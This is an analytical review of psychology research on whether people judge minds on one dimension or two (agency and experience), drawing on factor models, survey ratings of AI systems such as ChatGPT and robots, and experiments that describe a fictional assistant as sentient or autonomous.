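The correlations averaged about 0.87 in the 2007 data, which would be hard for this account to explain if the cues were independent. Each judgment would then have to draw on about 87% of all the cues, leaving hardly any difference between a question about fear and one about memory. But real cues are correlated, since things with eyes usually move by themselves too, so much less overlap would be enough to produce correlations this high.

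Thomson's result did not remove the general factor from test scores. According to *The Great Debate*, on general and specific abilities, most recent alternatives to Spearman's theory treat the factor as a statistical fact but differ in how they interpret it. Researchers who disagree about mind perception could likewise accept that the large first component exists and debate how to interpret it.

### A general factor with two specific factors

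A bifactor model divides each rating into three parts. One comes from a general factor that affects all the capacities, one comes from a specific factor for either agency or experience, and one is unique to the capacity being rated. The general, agency and experience factors are uncorrelated. In the more traditional higher-order model, the general factor affects the ratings only through agency and experience. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* (Cucina and Byle, 2017) compared the two models on mental tests taken by more than 1.7 million people. The bifactor model fitted better in over 90% of 166 comparisons.

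The invented ratings from the discussion of eigenvalues show what such a model adds. They cover nine agency capacities and nine experience capacities, with correlations of 0.95 within each set and 0.78 between the sets. If every capacity has the same loadings, the general factor must account for the 0.78 correlation between sets, so each capacity has a loading of √0.78, or 0.88, on it. The specific factor for each set accounts for the other 0.17 of the correlation within that set, which requires a loading of √0.17, or 0.41. The remaining 0.05 of each capacity's variance is unique to that capacity.

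When we add ratings together, the variance from what they share grows with the square of the number of ratings, while the variance unique to each rating grows only in proportion to that number. The general factor, shared by all 18 ratings, therefore contributes 18² × 0.78 = 252.7 to the variance of the total score. Each specific factor, shared by 9 ratings, contributes 9² × 0.17 = 13.8.

| Source of variance | Total of all 18 ratings | Total of the 9 agency ratings | Agency total minus experience total |
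|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | 252.7 (90%) | 63.2 (82%) | 0 |
| Specific factors | 27.5 (10%) | 13.8 (18%) | 27.5 (97%) |
| Individual capacities | 0.9 (0.3%) | 0.45 (0.6%) | 0.9 (3%) |

The total score almost entirely reflects the general factor, so it is close to the best single number a researcher could use for each entity. But 18% of the variance in the agency score is specific to agency, and the same share of the variance in the experience score is specific to experience. Subtracting one score from the other removes the general factor completely and leaves almost only the specific factors. The difference therefore reliably measures a real distinction between agency and experience, even though one dimension dominates and the two scores correlate at 0.82.

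The 18% figure depends on all the capacities behaving alike. Suppose instead that the general factor loads 0.975 on the agency capacities and 0.80 on the experience capacities. The product of the two loadings is still 0.78, so the correlations are the same. Agency now has no specific factor, and about 32% of the variance in the experience score is specific. The general factor's share of the total hardly changes, at 91%, but it would be natural to call that factor agency. Two factors that correlate at 0.82, with no general factor behind them, would fit the correlations just as exactly.

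As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a bifactor model of mind ratings. Tanibe and colleagues compared models with two and three factors and preferred three, but did not report one with a general factor. The second factor that Tzelios and colleagues rejected as too small might belong in a bifactor model, because a specific factor can be small and still measure something distinct.

Both good and bad results from the model need cautious interpretation. Petras argues in a thesis that bifactor models should be expected to produce weak specific factors when researchers use psychology's typical questionnaire designs, so a weak agency factor would not prove that agency is unimportant. Good fit is also not strong evidence for a general factor. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues, who study how readily models fit different kinds of data, give the example of the "p-factor", a proposed general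 factor of mental disorder. Hundreds of studies have appeared on it, and their support comes mostly from the good fit of a bifactor model.

Choosing better capacities to measure would help more than finding a model that fits better. With only two sets of capacities, agency and experience, the single correlation between them determines the product of their loadings on the general factor but not their ratio. Three sets, such as the body, heart and mind described by Weisman and colleagues, would give three correlations, enough to work out all three loadings.

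## Do machines fall on the same line as everything else?

If people judge minds on one dimension, an entity's rating for agency should predict its rating for experience. It does for rocks, which get low ratings for both, and for adult humans, who get high ratings for both. Machines are a harder case because engineers build them to plan routes or win games, but few people think a chess program can feel pain.

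The simplest version of the prediction is that all entities lie near a straight line on a graph of experience against agency. A looser version allows any curve, as long as experience never falls as agency rises. Even in the looser version, two entities with the same agency should have about the same experience, and no entity should rank above another on agency but below it on experience.

The robot in the 2007 survey was already an exception to this rule. Respondents rated its agency between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, but its experience about the same as a dead person's. However, the survey included only one robot, and most of the other 12 characters were human.

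### Fourteen AI systems and twelve other entities

Ali Ladak, Matti Wilks, Steve Loughnan and Jacy Reese Anthis compared many more machines in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. They recruited US residents through Prolific, an online platform, and matched the sample to the national population on age, sex and ethnicity. Of the 1,108 people who finished the survey, 975 passed all four attention checks. The researchers probably collected the ratings between 14 May 2024, the date of a news story that one of the images comes from, and April 2025, when the article appeared.

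The 14 AI systems were:

- three chatbots: ChatGPT, Replika (for companionship) and Wysa (for mental health support)
- two voice assistants, Alexa and Siri
- four robots: the vacuum cleaner Roomba, the four-legged industrial robot Spot, the humanoid Sophia and the robot puppy Jennie
- two game-playing programs: AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, and Cicero, which Meta designed for Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation
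- the image generator DALL-E, the task-performing program AgentGPT, and a Tesla Full Self-Driving car

The other 12 entities were an adult human, a toddler, a chimpanzee, a cat, a chicken, a crab, an ant, a corporation, a river, a hard drive, a rock and a plate. Each participant saw a random 13 of the 26, each with a name, a picture and a two-sentence description. Nearly 490 people therefore rated each entity.

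Participants answered on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"). The agency score was the average of two answers, one about making plans and working towards goals and one about exercising self-control. The experience score was the average of one answer about physical or emotional pain and one about physical or emotional pleasure. The next table gives the highest and lowest averages.

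| Entity | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 4.01, lowest of all 26 | Close to the plate's |
| Plate | Close to the rock's | 3.64, lowest of all 26 |
| Roomba | Above Jennie's | 4.86, lowest AI system |
| Jennie | 21.85, lowest AI system | 16.87, highest AI system |
| Cicero | 39.42, highest AI system | Between Roomba's and Jennie's |
| Adult human | 93.72, highest of all 26 | 96.93, highest of all 26 |

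The machines' agency ratings run from Jennie to Cicero, a range about a fifth as wide as the gap between a rock and an adult human. Their experience ratings run from Roomba to Jennie, a range about an eighth as wide as the gap between a plate and an adult human, and all of them are near the bottom.

### Where the line breaks

A straight line from the bottom corner of the graph, at 4.01 for agency and 3.64 for experience, to the adult human at the top rises 1.04 points in experience for each point of agency. On that line, Jennie's agency rating of 21.85 predicts an experience rating of about 22, not very far from the actual 16.87. Cicero's agency rating of 39.42 predicts about 40, but participants rated its experience below Jennie's.

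The line also predicts the wrong order for the 14 AI systems. It puts Jennie lowest on experience and Cicero highest, but people rated Jennie highest.

A curve fits no better than a straight line. Cicero's agency rating did not differ significantly from a toddler's or a chicken's, but its experience rating was far below both. A curve gives only one level of experience for each level of agency, so it can't pass near both Cicero and the toddler. Participants also rated every animal much higher in experience than every AI system, and even the ant, the lowest-rated animal, was well above Jennie.

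The corporation is also an exception. Participants gave it much more agency than any AI system but only slightly more experience than Jennie. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may come to see AI systems more like corporations as the systems advance. Institutions and machines both seem to depart from the line towards thinking without feeling, while the toddler departs in the opposite direction.

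Averaging each entity's two ratings into a single score hides these differences. Jennie, the robot puppy, would score 19.4. Cicero, the Diplomacy player, would score between 22 and 28, since its experience rating lies between Roomba's and Jennie's. The two would be only three to nine points apart on a 100-point scale, although participants saw them as nearly opposite kinds of machine. The single score would still place AI systems as a group above rocks and plates and below animals.

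Perhaps people first decide that something is a machine, which keeps its experience rating close to zero, and then judge its agency by what it does. Similarly, Martini and colleagues found that ratings of robot heads rose only once human features appeared. Ladak and colleagues relate their results to the theory that people treat AI as a new category, neither fully animate nor fully inanimate. They attribute Jennie's higher experience rating to its lifelike appearance and social purpose.

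The descriptions may have exaggerated the contrast between Jennie and Cicero. Participants read that Jennie provides "companionship and emotional support" and responds to touch with realistic movements and facial expressions. They read that Cicero can negotiate, cooperate and deceive in competition with the best human players. The researchers report that participants were unfamiliar with several of the 14 systems, so many had probably heard of neither Jennie nor Cicero and relied mostly on these descriptions. This is less of a problem for the comparison with toddlers and chickens, because everyone is familiar with them.

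Someone who thinks people judge minds on a single dimension could also object that "planning" means less when people apply it to a machine. People who say that Cicero makes plans may be describing what the program does without attributing a mind to it. The ratings can't rule this out. But if it's true, the usual agency questions measure mind in animals and something else in machines, so a single score based on those questions wouldn't measure mind in machines.

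### Correlations with and without the other entities

The article gives exact averages for the extremes and plots the rest on graphs. It also describes which systems differed and whether the difference was small, medium or large, which is enough to estimate roughly how agency and experience correlate. In the next table, figures with asterisks are exact and the others are estimates chosen to fit those descriptions.

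| AI systems | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 39.42* | 7.5 |
| AlphaZero | 37 | 7.5 |
| Sophia | 37 | 11 |
| Full Self-Driving car | 37 | 6 |
| AgentGPT, Spot | 33 | 6 |
| Replika | 30 | 11 |
| Wysa | 30 | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT | 30 | 6 |
| Alexa, Siri, DALL-E | 26 | 6 |
| Roomba | 26 | 4.86* |
| Jennie | 21.85* | 16.87* |

Across these 14 systems, the correlation is about −0.2. If the four agency ratings of 26 were 24 instead, it would be −0.1, and if they were 28, it would be −0.3. The correlation is negative only because of Jennie, the puppy. Among the other 13 systems, it is about 0.4.

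The estimate for all 26 entities is rougher, because most of the other 12 are described only in words, such as "moderate to high" agency for animals. With plausible values for them, the correlation between agency and experience is about 0.7. By the formula for two scores, a single component would then account for about 85% of the variance, as much as in the 2022 studies. So agency and experience could have almost no positive relation among 14 of the 26 entities, and the first component would still account for most of the variance, as it did in the invented list with rocks and adults.

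The weak correlation among the machines is not by itself strong evidence against a single dimension, because the 14 systems cover a narrow range, where small departures from a line can hide the overall trend. The comparison between Cicero and the toddler is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how widely the machines are spread.

### The factor analysis

Ladak and colleagues also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which ratings belong to which factor and check how well that model reproduces the correlations among the ratings. Their model assigned eight ratings to four factors: agency, experience, and two factors for moral judgments of the same entities. They found strong support for this model and only weak support for alternatives with one or two factors.

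This counts against a single factor for all eight ratings, but four of those ratings were moral judgments. People might judge minds on one dimension and still consider other things when deciding how wrong it would be to harm a river. A one-factor model of all eight ratings would then fail even if one factor described the four mental capacities well. A more direct test would compare one-factor and two-factor models of the mental capacities alone.

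Having only two questions for each factor is another limitation. The researchers report a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.97 for experience and 0.83 for agency. For two questions with equal variance, alpha is

2r / (1 + r),

where r is the correlation between them. Ratings of pain and pleasure must therefore have correlated at about 0.94, and ratings of planning and self-control at about 0.71.

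A single factor could reproduce both correlations if pain and pleasure each loaded on it at about 0.97, and planning and self-control each at about 0.84. Pain and planning would then have to correlate at about 0.82, the product of their loadings. If the actual correlation is lower, one factor is not enough to explain these four ratings.

It might be lower because people distinguish feeling from planning, as the two-dimension view holds. Or people may have given nearly the same answer about pain and pleasure because the questions were on the same page and differed by one word. Two questions per factor are too few to tell these explanations apart. Adding hunger and fear to the experience questions, and memory and communication to the agency questions, would help, because similar wording should affect those answers less.

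### Eight devices and an early ChatGPT

Oliver Jacobs, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, has studied machines using the same two dimensions. His 2025 thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, reports eleven experiments from 2020–2024. One of his studies, published in 2022 and probably based on ratings from 2020 or 2021, compared eight real devices with other entities, including bacteria and chimpanzees. The devices were Alexa, Siri, Roomba, Sophia, the humanoid robot Atlas, the video-call robot Beam, Maslo and Sphero.

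*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* reports that, of the eight devices, participants rated Roomba lowest in experience and Beam lowest in agency. Sophia and Atlas, the two robots that look most like people, were rated highest, which partly fits a single dimension. But participants rated all eight devices as having less agency than a frog, and more agency but less experience than a human foetus.

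Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone then studied ChatGPT. They posted their results in March 2023, within four months of its release, so participants were rating a very early version. Participants rated ChatGPT higher on agency than on experience, and both ratings rose after they read three short prompts and ChatGPT's replies.

The two ratings may have risen together because one judgment influenced the other. But a chatbot's replies can sound both intelligent and friendly, so participants may instead have revised two separate judgments at once.

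Another result in the thesis separates experience from agency. Jacobs found that loneliness predicted how much experience people attributed to large language models (the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT), but not how much agency. The effect depended on how much exposure people already had to such models. If the two ratings reflected a single judgment, anything that predicted one should also have predicted the other, at least weakly.

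### Newer ratings of chatbots and AI in general

Stone's results are further from the line. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, a conference poster from October 2025, reports ratings by 529 people. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots but below adults on a factor called Thinking. On Experience, they rated it below everything except robots. The order of ChatGPT and the animals therefore reversed between the two factors, as did the order of the eight devices and the foetus.

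This seems to conflict with *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, where people rated ChatGPT as having less agency than an ant. Opinions of ChatGPT may have risen since, but a more likely explanation is that the studies asked different questions. Ladak and his co-authors asked about planning and self-control, and an ant that builds a nest and carries food home seems to have goals in a way that a chatbot waiting for a question does not. Thinking is closer to what people use ChatGPT for. If the questions explain the difference, how far a machine is from the line depends heavily on which capacities are used to measure agency.

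*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes attributions of experience, such as emotions and consciousness, from attributions of intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, much as Stone does.

The most recent ratings come from *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026). Researchers approached people at community fairs, shops, campus centres and a museum, and 46 of them rated AI in general on questions based on the 2007 survey. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. The highest rating anyone gave was 6.14 for agency and 4.7 for experience.

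Among the people who rated AI, agency and experience scores correlated at 0.475. Those who credited AI with more agency also tended to credit it with more experience, but each score accounted for only 23% of the variance in the other. The correlation is low partly because of measurement error. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities, 0.81 and 0.91, corrects for this error and raises the correlation to 0.55.

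That is still well below 1, the value we would expect if both sets of questions measured the same judgment. But the analyses of these ratings included only about 38 people, so the uncorrected correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

Participants then read a description that either presented a Replika companion named Jackie as having a mind or denied that it had one, and talked with Jackie for 15 minutes. Across both groups, they rated Jackie an average of 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience. Even after talking with a chatbot designed to seem warm and personal, people were about as sceptical of its feelings as they had been of AI in general.

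Low averages can hide disagreement, though. In Ladak and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's average rating for experience did not differ significantly from a rock's. Yet in a nationally representative US survey that Anthis and others published in 2024, 10% of people believed that ChatGPT was sentient, defined as having positive and negative experiences. Those people might place ChatGPT closer to the line.

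The next table lists the ratings in the order researchers collected them. Where the exact date is unclear, it gives the latest or most likely one.

| Ratings collected | What people rated | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early 2007 (Gray and colleagues) | A social robot | Between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child | About the same as a dead person |
| Probably 2020 or 2021 (Jacobs and co-authors) | Eight devices | Above a foetus, below a frog | Below a foetus |
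| Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and March 2023 (Jacobs and co-authors) | ChatGPT | Higher than its experience | Lower than its agency |
| Probably May 2024 to early 2025 (Ladak and colleagues) | 14 AI systems | 21.85 to 39.42 out of 100 | 4.86 to 16.87 out of 100 |
| By October 2025 (Stone) | ChatGPT | Above infants, animals and robots on Thinking | Below all but robots |
| By October 2026 (Banks and Li) | AI in general | 4.24 on a scale from 1 to 7 | 2.31 on a scale from 1 to 7 |
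| By October 2026 (Banks and Li) | A Replika companion | 3.92 on a scale from 1 to 7 | 2.29 on a scale from 1 to 7 |

People rated machines higher on agency than on experience in each of these studies, over almost 20 years and with very different technology. The scales and comparison entities changed too much between studies to show whether the gap has widened or narrowed. The gap may well change, since people now use chatbots far more than they did in 2023. In a Psychology Today column about a 2026 article by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, one of the researchers suggests that familiarity may make chatbots seem less like tools and more like social actors. If that raised experience ratings more than agency ratings, machines would move closer to the line.

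## Does making a machine seem more feeling also make it seem more capable?

People rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading its replies, but the replies may have contained evidence of both. Researchers can instead vary the information about one capacity only. They write two descriptions of the same machine that differ in whether it can feel, randomly assign people to read one of them, and ask everyone to rate the machine on both feeling and planning. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other ways, such as how readily they give high ratings. If the planning ratings then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the information about feeling.

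If people have a single concept of mind, making a machine seem more able to feel should also make it seem considerably more able to plan. But people with separate concepts might show the same effect by inferring one capacity from the other. For example, they might reason that a machine in pain must want the pain to stop, and that anything with wants must also make choices. Finding no effect is therefore more informative than finding one, because a single concept can't easily explain why the effect is missing.

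Describing both capacities to people helps show whether they infer one from the other or have a single concept of mind. Someone who has read that a machine feels but cannot choose its own goals doesn't need to infer either capacity from the other. If that person had only one concept of mind, they should still struggle to rate the two capacities far apart.

### A supercomputer that feels hunger

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) gave 45 people a questionnaire about an imaginary supercomputer, the Delta-Cray. One group read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful. Another read that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, and a third read that it could act independently, control itself and plan ahead. Everyone then rated it from 1 to 5 on two agency questions (planning and self-control) and two experience questions (pain and fear). Gray and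 Wegner were mainly interested in how uneasy the computer made people, and used these ratings to check that the descriptions had worked.

| Description | Perceived agency | Perceived experience |
|---|---|---|
| Normal but more powerful | 1.83 | 1.03 |
| Can feel | 1.83 | 4.53 |
| Can plan and control itself | 3.97 | 1.03 |

The description of feeling raised perceived experience by 3.50 points and did not change average perceived agency at all. The description of planning raised perceived agency by 2.14 points and did not change perceived experience.

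The first of these results is less precise than it looks because each group had only about 15 people. The true effect of feeling on agency could plausibly have been a rise of 0.6 points, almost 30% of the rise when people read about planning directly. The experiment makes very large spillover unlikely but can't rule out a modest amount.

The result for experience is more precise because almost everyone was confident that the computer felt nothing, even after reading that it could plan. The average rating of 1.03 and its small spread are what we would see if 14 of 15 people gave the lowest rating to both pain and fear, and the other person rated one of them a point higher.

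In another experiment, Gray and Wegner changed a robot's appearance instead of its description. People watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a robot with a humanlike face, filmed either from the front or from behind, where only its wiring and electrical parts were visible. Those who saw the face rated Kaspar higher on experience (1.71 against 1.30) but about the same on agency (1.87 against 2.00).

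The researchers also described a man who had lost either the ability to feel or the ability to plan. People who read that he could not feel rated his agency at 3.50, compared with 4.14 for a normal man. People who read that he could not plan rated his experience at 4.10, slightly above the normal man's 3.68. Neither difference was statistically significant. The drop in agency could still be real, because with only 44 people in three groups, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

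Experiments with physical robots are harder to interpret, because people bring expectations that a short demonstration may not change. In *Mind in the Machine*, Lefkeli, Akgun and colleagues (2018) programmed a small toy robot called Cozmo to show high or low agency and high or low experience to 49 students. Cozmo's displays of agency made no significant difference to the ratings. During the experiment, the researchers noticed that students already expected agency, so they asked the remaining 34 about their expectations beforehand. On a 10-point scale, these students' expectations averaged 6.65 for agency and 3.29 for experience. The paper does not report whether displays of emotion changed perceived agency, so it provides little evidence about whether making a robot seem more feeling also makes it seem more capable.

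In *EmoACT* (2025), researchers gave a robot synthetic emotions. People rated a highly expressive version above the basic robot on experience. A less expressive version differed from the basic robot on agency but not on experience, which would be unexpected if both ratings came from one judgment.

### Describing an assistant as autonomous or sentient

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, by Janet Pauketat, Daniel Shank, Aikaterina Manoli and Jacy Reese Anthis, reports the largest experiments on spillover. Across four experiments, 2,702 US adults read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information.

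The researchers define autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself. It overlaps with agency but puts more weight on independence and self-chosen goals than on thinking or memory. Sentience is the capacity to sense and feel, which is close to experience. The researchers measured each with six questions answered on a scale from 0 to 100, such as whether Corion could decide its own goals or feel pain.

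In the first experiment, 254 people read seven statements and a short story that presented a machine called Corion as either autonomous or not. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, then gave up its calculations to read about wind and heat. The other Corion stayed off until someone needed a calculation. Average autonomy ratings were 74.74 for the autonomous Corion and 11.58 for the other, so people had taken in the description. The autonomous Corion also scored about 30 points higher for sentience, although the text had not mentioned sentience.

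The second experiment reversed this with 256 new people. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and the other felt nothing. On average, people rated the sentient Corion 69.37 for sentience and the other 6.45. They also rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher for autonomy.

The third and fourth experiments varied both capacities. One group read that Corion had both, another that it had neither, and two that it had only one. Pauketat and colleagues labelled the capacities "autonomy" and "sentience" in the third experiment but removed the labels in the fourth, in case the words themselves brought other ideas to mind.

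We can compare the experiments using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. Pauketat and colleagues report d for the first two experiments. For the other two they report F, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. When N people are split about equally between two groups, d is roughly 2√(F/N).

| What people read | Effect of sentience on perceived autonomy (d) | Effect of autonomy on perceived sentience (d) |
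|---|---|---|
| One capacity only (256 and 254 people) | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Both capacities, with labels (741 people) | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Both capacities, without labels (1,451 people) | 0.42 | 0.24 |

Spillover was very large when the text left the other capacity open, and much smaller when it covered both. In the first two experiments, a description of sentience raised perceived autonomy 59% as much as a description of autonomy did. In the third and fourth, it raised it only 13% and 17% as much. In the other direction, the figures were 47%, then 8% and 10%. (In the terms Pauketat and colleagues use for the later experiments, spillover accounted for 2% to 5% of the variance and the direct effects for 62% to 74%.)

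This pattern suggests that most of the spillover occurred because people who did not know whether a feeling machine could choose its own goals guessed that it could. Most of the effect disappeared when people were told whether it could. The effect might also have shrunk for other reasons, since the third experiment took place after ChatGPT's release and the first two apparently did not.

The story about the autonomous Corion implies that it noticed the breeze, and one of the sentience questions asked about perceiving with the senses, so some people may have been reporting what they had read. The comparison groups read that Corion had no senses or emotions, or that it could not act independently. Denying either sentience or autonomy may have lowered ratings of the other. Gray and Wegner may have found no spillover partly because their comparison group read only about a powerful computer.

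In the later experiments, by contrast, people read the answers before they gave their ratings. Someone who reads that Corion "does not act independently" and is then asked whether it controls itself can repeat the text without judging anything. The amount of spillover in everyday judgments probably lies between the two sets of figures.

### Why feeling suggests choice more than choice suggests feeling

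Sentience affected perceived autonomy more than autonomy affected perceived sentience in all three comparisons. In the first comparison, the gap was about 7 points with a margin of error of about 8, so it could be due to chance. The fourth experiment was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain its gap.

Describing Corion as sentient raised its perceived autonomy much less than describing it as autonomous did. This is evidence against explaining the asymmetry with a single dimension, on which the description of sentience made Corion seem to have more mind overall. In that case, the description of sentience should have raised both ratings more than the description of autonomy did.

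The results are easier to explain if people infer autonomy from feeling more readily than they infer feeling from autonomy. People know plenty of machines that act on their own without feeling anything, such as robot vacuum cleaners. They know few things that feel but never act on what they feel, and Pauketat and colleagues mention that a sentient AI without autonomy is hard to imagine. In one of their pilot studies, people included free will among the capacities they associated with sentience, so for these people, calling a machine sentient already implies something about its choices.

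Earlier experiments that Pauketat and colleagues review found conflicting effects of perceived autonomy on perceived feeling. In one, people who saw robotic dogs as more autonomous also saw them as more sentient. In another, perceived autonomy made AI seem less capable of pain and pleasure, which a single dimension can't explain. In a third, people attributed more emotion, but no more cognition, to robots with a social role than to robots with an economic role.

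The researchers also averaged six ratings of thinking and feeling into a general measure of mind. Sentience raised this average by about 45 points and autonomy by about 28. Pauketat and colleagues take this as support for the view that sentience underlies mind perception. A simpler explanation is that everyone had read that Corion solves problems, so ratings of thinking probably had less room to rise than ratings of feeling.

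The second experiment also shows how spillover can produce the kind of correlation that the one-dimension view relies on. Its ratings of autonomy and sentience correlated at 0.78, so a single component would explain 89% of their variance. In the third experiment, people rated the same imaginary assistant on the same scales, but the researchers varied the two capacities independently. In that design, the effects of the descriptions alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.15.

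### Videos about companions, tools and machines

Outside a laboratory, people more often hear a machine described as a friend or a tool than read a list of its capacities. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such descriptions in November 2024 on 470 US adults with little technical knowledge. Participants watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. They then rated language models from 1 to 7 on 40 capacities.

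The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word, and the tool video gave tips for getting useful answers. The companion video compared talking to a language model with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you". Factor analysis sorted the capacities into three groups, which the researchers called cognitive, emotional and physiological.

| Capacities | Companion video | All other groups | Difference |
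|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.53 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.02 |

Cognitive and emotional ratings rose by the same amount, as they might if both depended on one judgment. The machine and tool videos did not change any of the three groups reliably. (The ratings were not equally free to move, though. A rise of 0.53 covers 21% of the remaining distance to the top of the scale for cognitive capacities, but 10% for emotional ones.)

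The equal rise is weak evidence of spillover because the companion video covered both kinds of capacity. It described language models as developing world knowledge and showing empathy, and ended by calling them "social and intelligent beings", so viewers could have revised two separate judgments. Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities the video mentioned and still found higher ratings overall, so viewers went beyond what they had heard. That result doesn't show whether they inferred thinking from feeling or inferred each from separate hints in the video. Viewers also rated language models as more human-like, which fits the idea that people judge how much a machine resembles a human.

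The physiological ratings are harder to reconcile with one dimension. People are more willing to attribute hunger than reasoning to animals, but the language model's ratings show the opposite pattern, with 5.00 for cognitive capacities and 1.14 for physiological ones. Making the model seem more like a friend left the physiological rating almost unchanged, even though it was near the bottom of the scale and had room to rise.

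The name "emotional" is also misleading, because that group included free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness as well as feelings such as happiness. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people in August 2025, they used only the first five of these to represent the emotional group, and also asked about five cognitive capacities. The companion video had much the same effect as before. This confirms that the video makes language models seem to have more intentions and self-awareness, but the researchers did not ask about any feelings this time.

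In the second study, the average cognitive rating was 5.22, down from 5.58 nine months earlier, while the average emotional rating hardly changed (2.19, compared with 2.14). The researchers suggest that cognitive ratings fell because people had become more familiar with the technology, though they had also screened participants differently.

Some participants gave their ratings after a question-answering task designed to study reliance on chatbots, in which many of a fictitious chatbot's answers were wrong or self-contradictory. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who did the task first gave lower cognitive ratings than the others (5.41 against 5.83). The tool group showed a similar difference (4.79 against 5.33). Neither group's emotional ratings fell reliably. The bad answers thus seem to have lowered only the cognitive ratings, but the comparison was exploratory, and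 the task had no reliable effect across all the video groups combined.

### The result that would count against one dimension

If a machine's place on a single scale of mind determines its ratings for both sentience and autonomy, new information can change those ratings only by moving the machine along the scale. If both ratings rise linearly along the scale, they must always rise in the same proportion. For example, if describing a machine as feeling raises its autonomy rating half as much as its sentience rating, describing it as autonomous must raise them in that same ratio. The Corion experiments allow a direct check of this prediction.

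| What people read | Rise in autonomy per unit of sentience, after reading about sentience | Rise in autonomy per unit of sentience, after reading about autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| One capacity only | 0.59 | 2.1 |
| Both capacities, with labels | 0.13 | 13 |
| Both capacities, without labels | 0.17 | 10 |

The two numbers in each row are far apart, but they should be equal if both ratings follow a single dimension in a straight line. The autonomous but unfeeling Corion scored higher on autonomy, and the feeling but dependent Corion scored higher on sentience. A single dimension can't explain this even if we allow curves instead of straight lines, because whichever Corion has more mind should score at least as high on both ratings.

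Someone who believes in one dimension can reply that this shows only that people remember what they read, and that the claim was about how people judge a mind when nobody has told them the answer. The fairest test would therefore compare a description of only a machine's feelings with a neutral description, and ask people how well the machine can plan. If the first description made people attribute much more feeling to the machine but no more planning ability, a single concept of mind would be very hard to defend. Gray and Wegner got that result with their supercomputer, but they tested only 45 people. Repeating the experiment with several hundred would show whether the spillover is close to zero or nearer to the 59% that Pauketat and colleagues found when they described sentience alone.

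## Does a second dimension predict anything that a single score misses?

A researcher who reports one mind score for each entity in effect adds its agency and experience ratings together. The total can describe the ratings very well and still fail to predict other judgments about the same entities. Suppose agency (A) and experience (E) each have variance 1 and correlate at r. The covariance of A + E with A − E is then

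1 − r + r − 1 = 0,

so the total and the difference are uncorrelated whatever r is. If an outcome depends only on how far an entity's agency exceeds its experience, the total can't predict it at all. This is true even when r is 0.7 and the total accounts for 85% of the variance in the two ratings.

Most outcomes will be less extreme. If an outcome equals aA + eE, the total explains this share of its variance:

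(a + e)²(1 + r) / [(a + e)²(1 + r) + (a − e)²(1 − r)].

| What the outcome depends on | Share the total explains, r = 0.7 | Share the total explains, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and experience equally | 100% | 100% |
| Agency twice as much as experience | 98% | 90% |
| Agency only | 85% | 50% |
| Twice agency, minus experience | 39% | 10% |
| Agency minus experience | 0% | 0% |

A single score predicts poorly when agency and experience affect the outcome in opposite directions. When both raise the outcome, the score loses little accuracy if agency and experience are strongly correlated, and more if they aren't. The right-hand column is closer to the 14 AI systems in the 2025 study, whose average agency and experience had almost no positive relation.

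### Punishment and harm

Two of the personal judgments in the 2007 survey can be used to test this. Respondents chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death, and which would be more painful for them to harm if forced to. Gray and colleagues correlated the 13 characters' results with their scores on Agency and Experience. Most of the 2,040 respondents completed only one survey, so the judgments of punishment came mostly from different people than the judgments of planning or fear. Individual answering habits therefore can't explain the correlations.

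The first two rows of the next table give the published correlations. The other rows are estimates from the published loadings.

| Correlated with | Deserving punishment | Painful to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agency factor | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Experience factor | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Plain average of the seven agency capacities | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Plain average of the 11 experience capacities | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| General component, before rotation | 0.73 | 0.79 |
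| Contrast of feeling with self-control, before rotation | −0.43 | 0.41 |

In the published figures, each judgment has a correlation of only about 0.2 with the dimension that predicts it less well, in large part because the rotation forces the two factors to be uncorrelated. With plain averages, these correlations rise to 0.64. A character that people credit with feeling usually gets credit for self-control too, so either average predicts both judgments fairly well.

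The last two rows are the fairest test of a single score. The general component alone explains 54% of the variance in punishment and 62% of the variance in harm. Adding the contrast raises these figures to 72% and 79%, gains of 18 and 17 percentage points, even though the contrast accounted for only 8% of the variance in the mind ratings. Of two characters with the same overall level of mind, respondents tended to find the one with more self-control more deserving of punishment and the one with more feeling more painful to harm.

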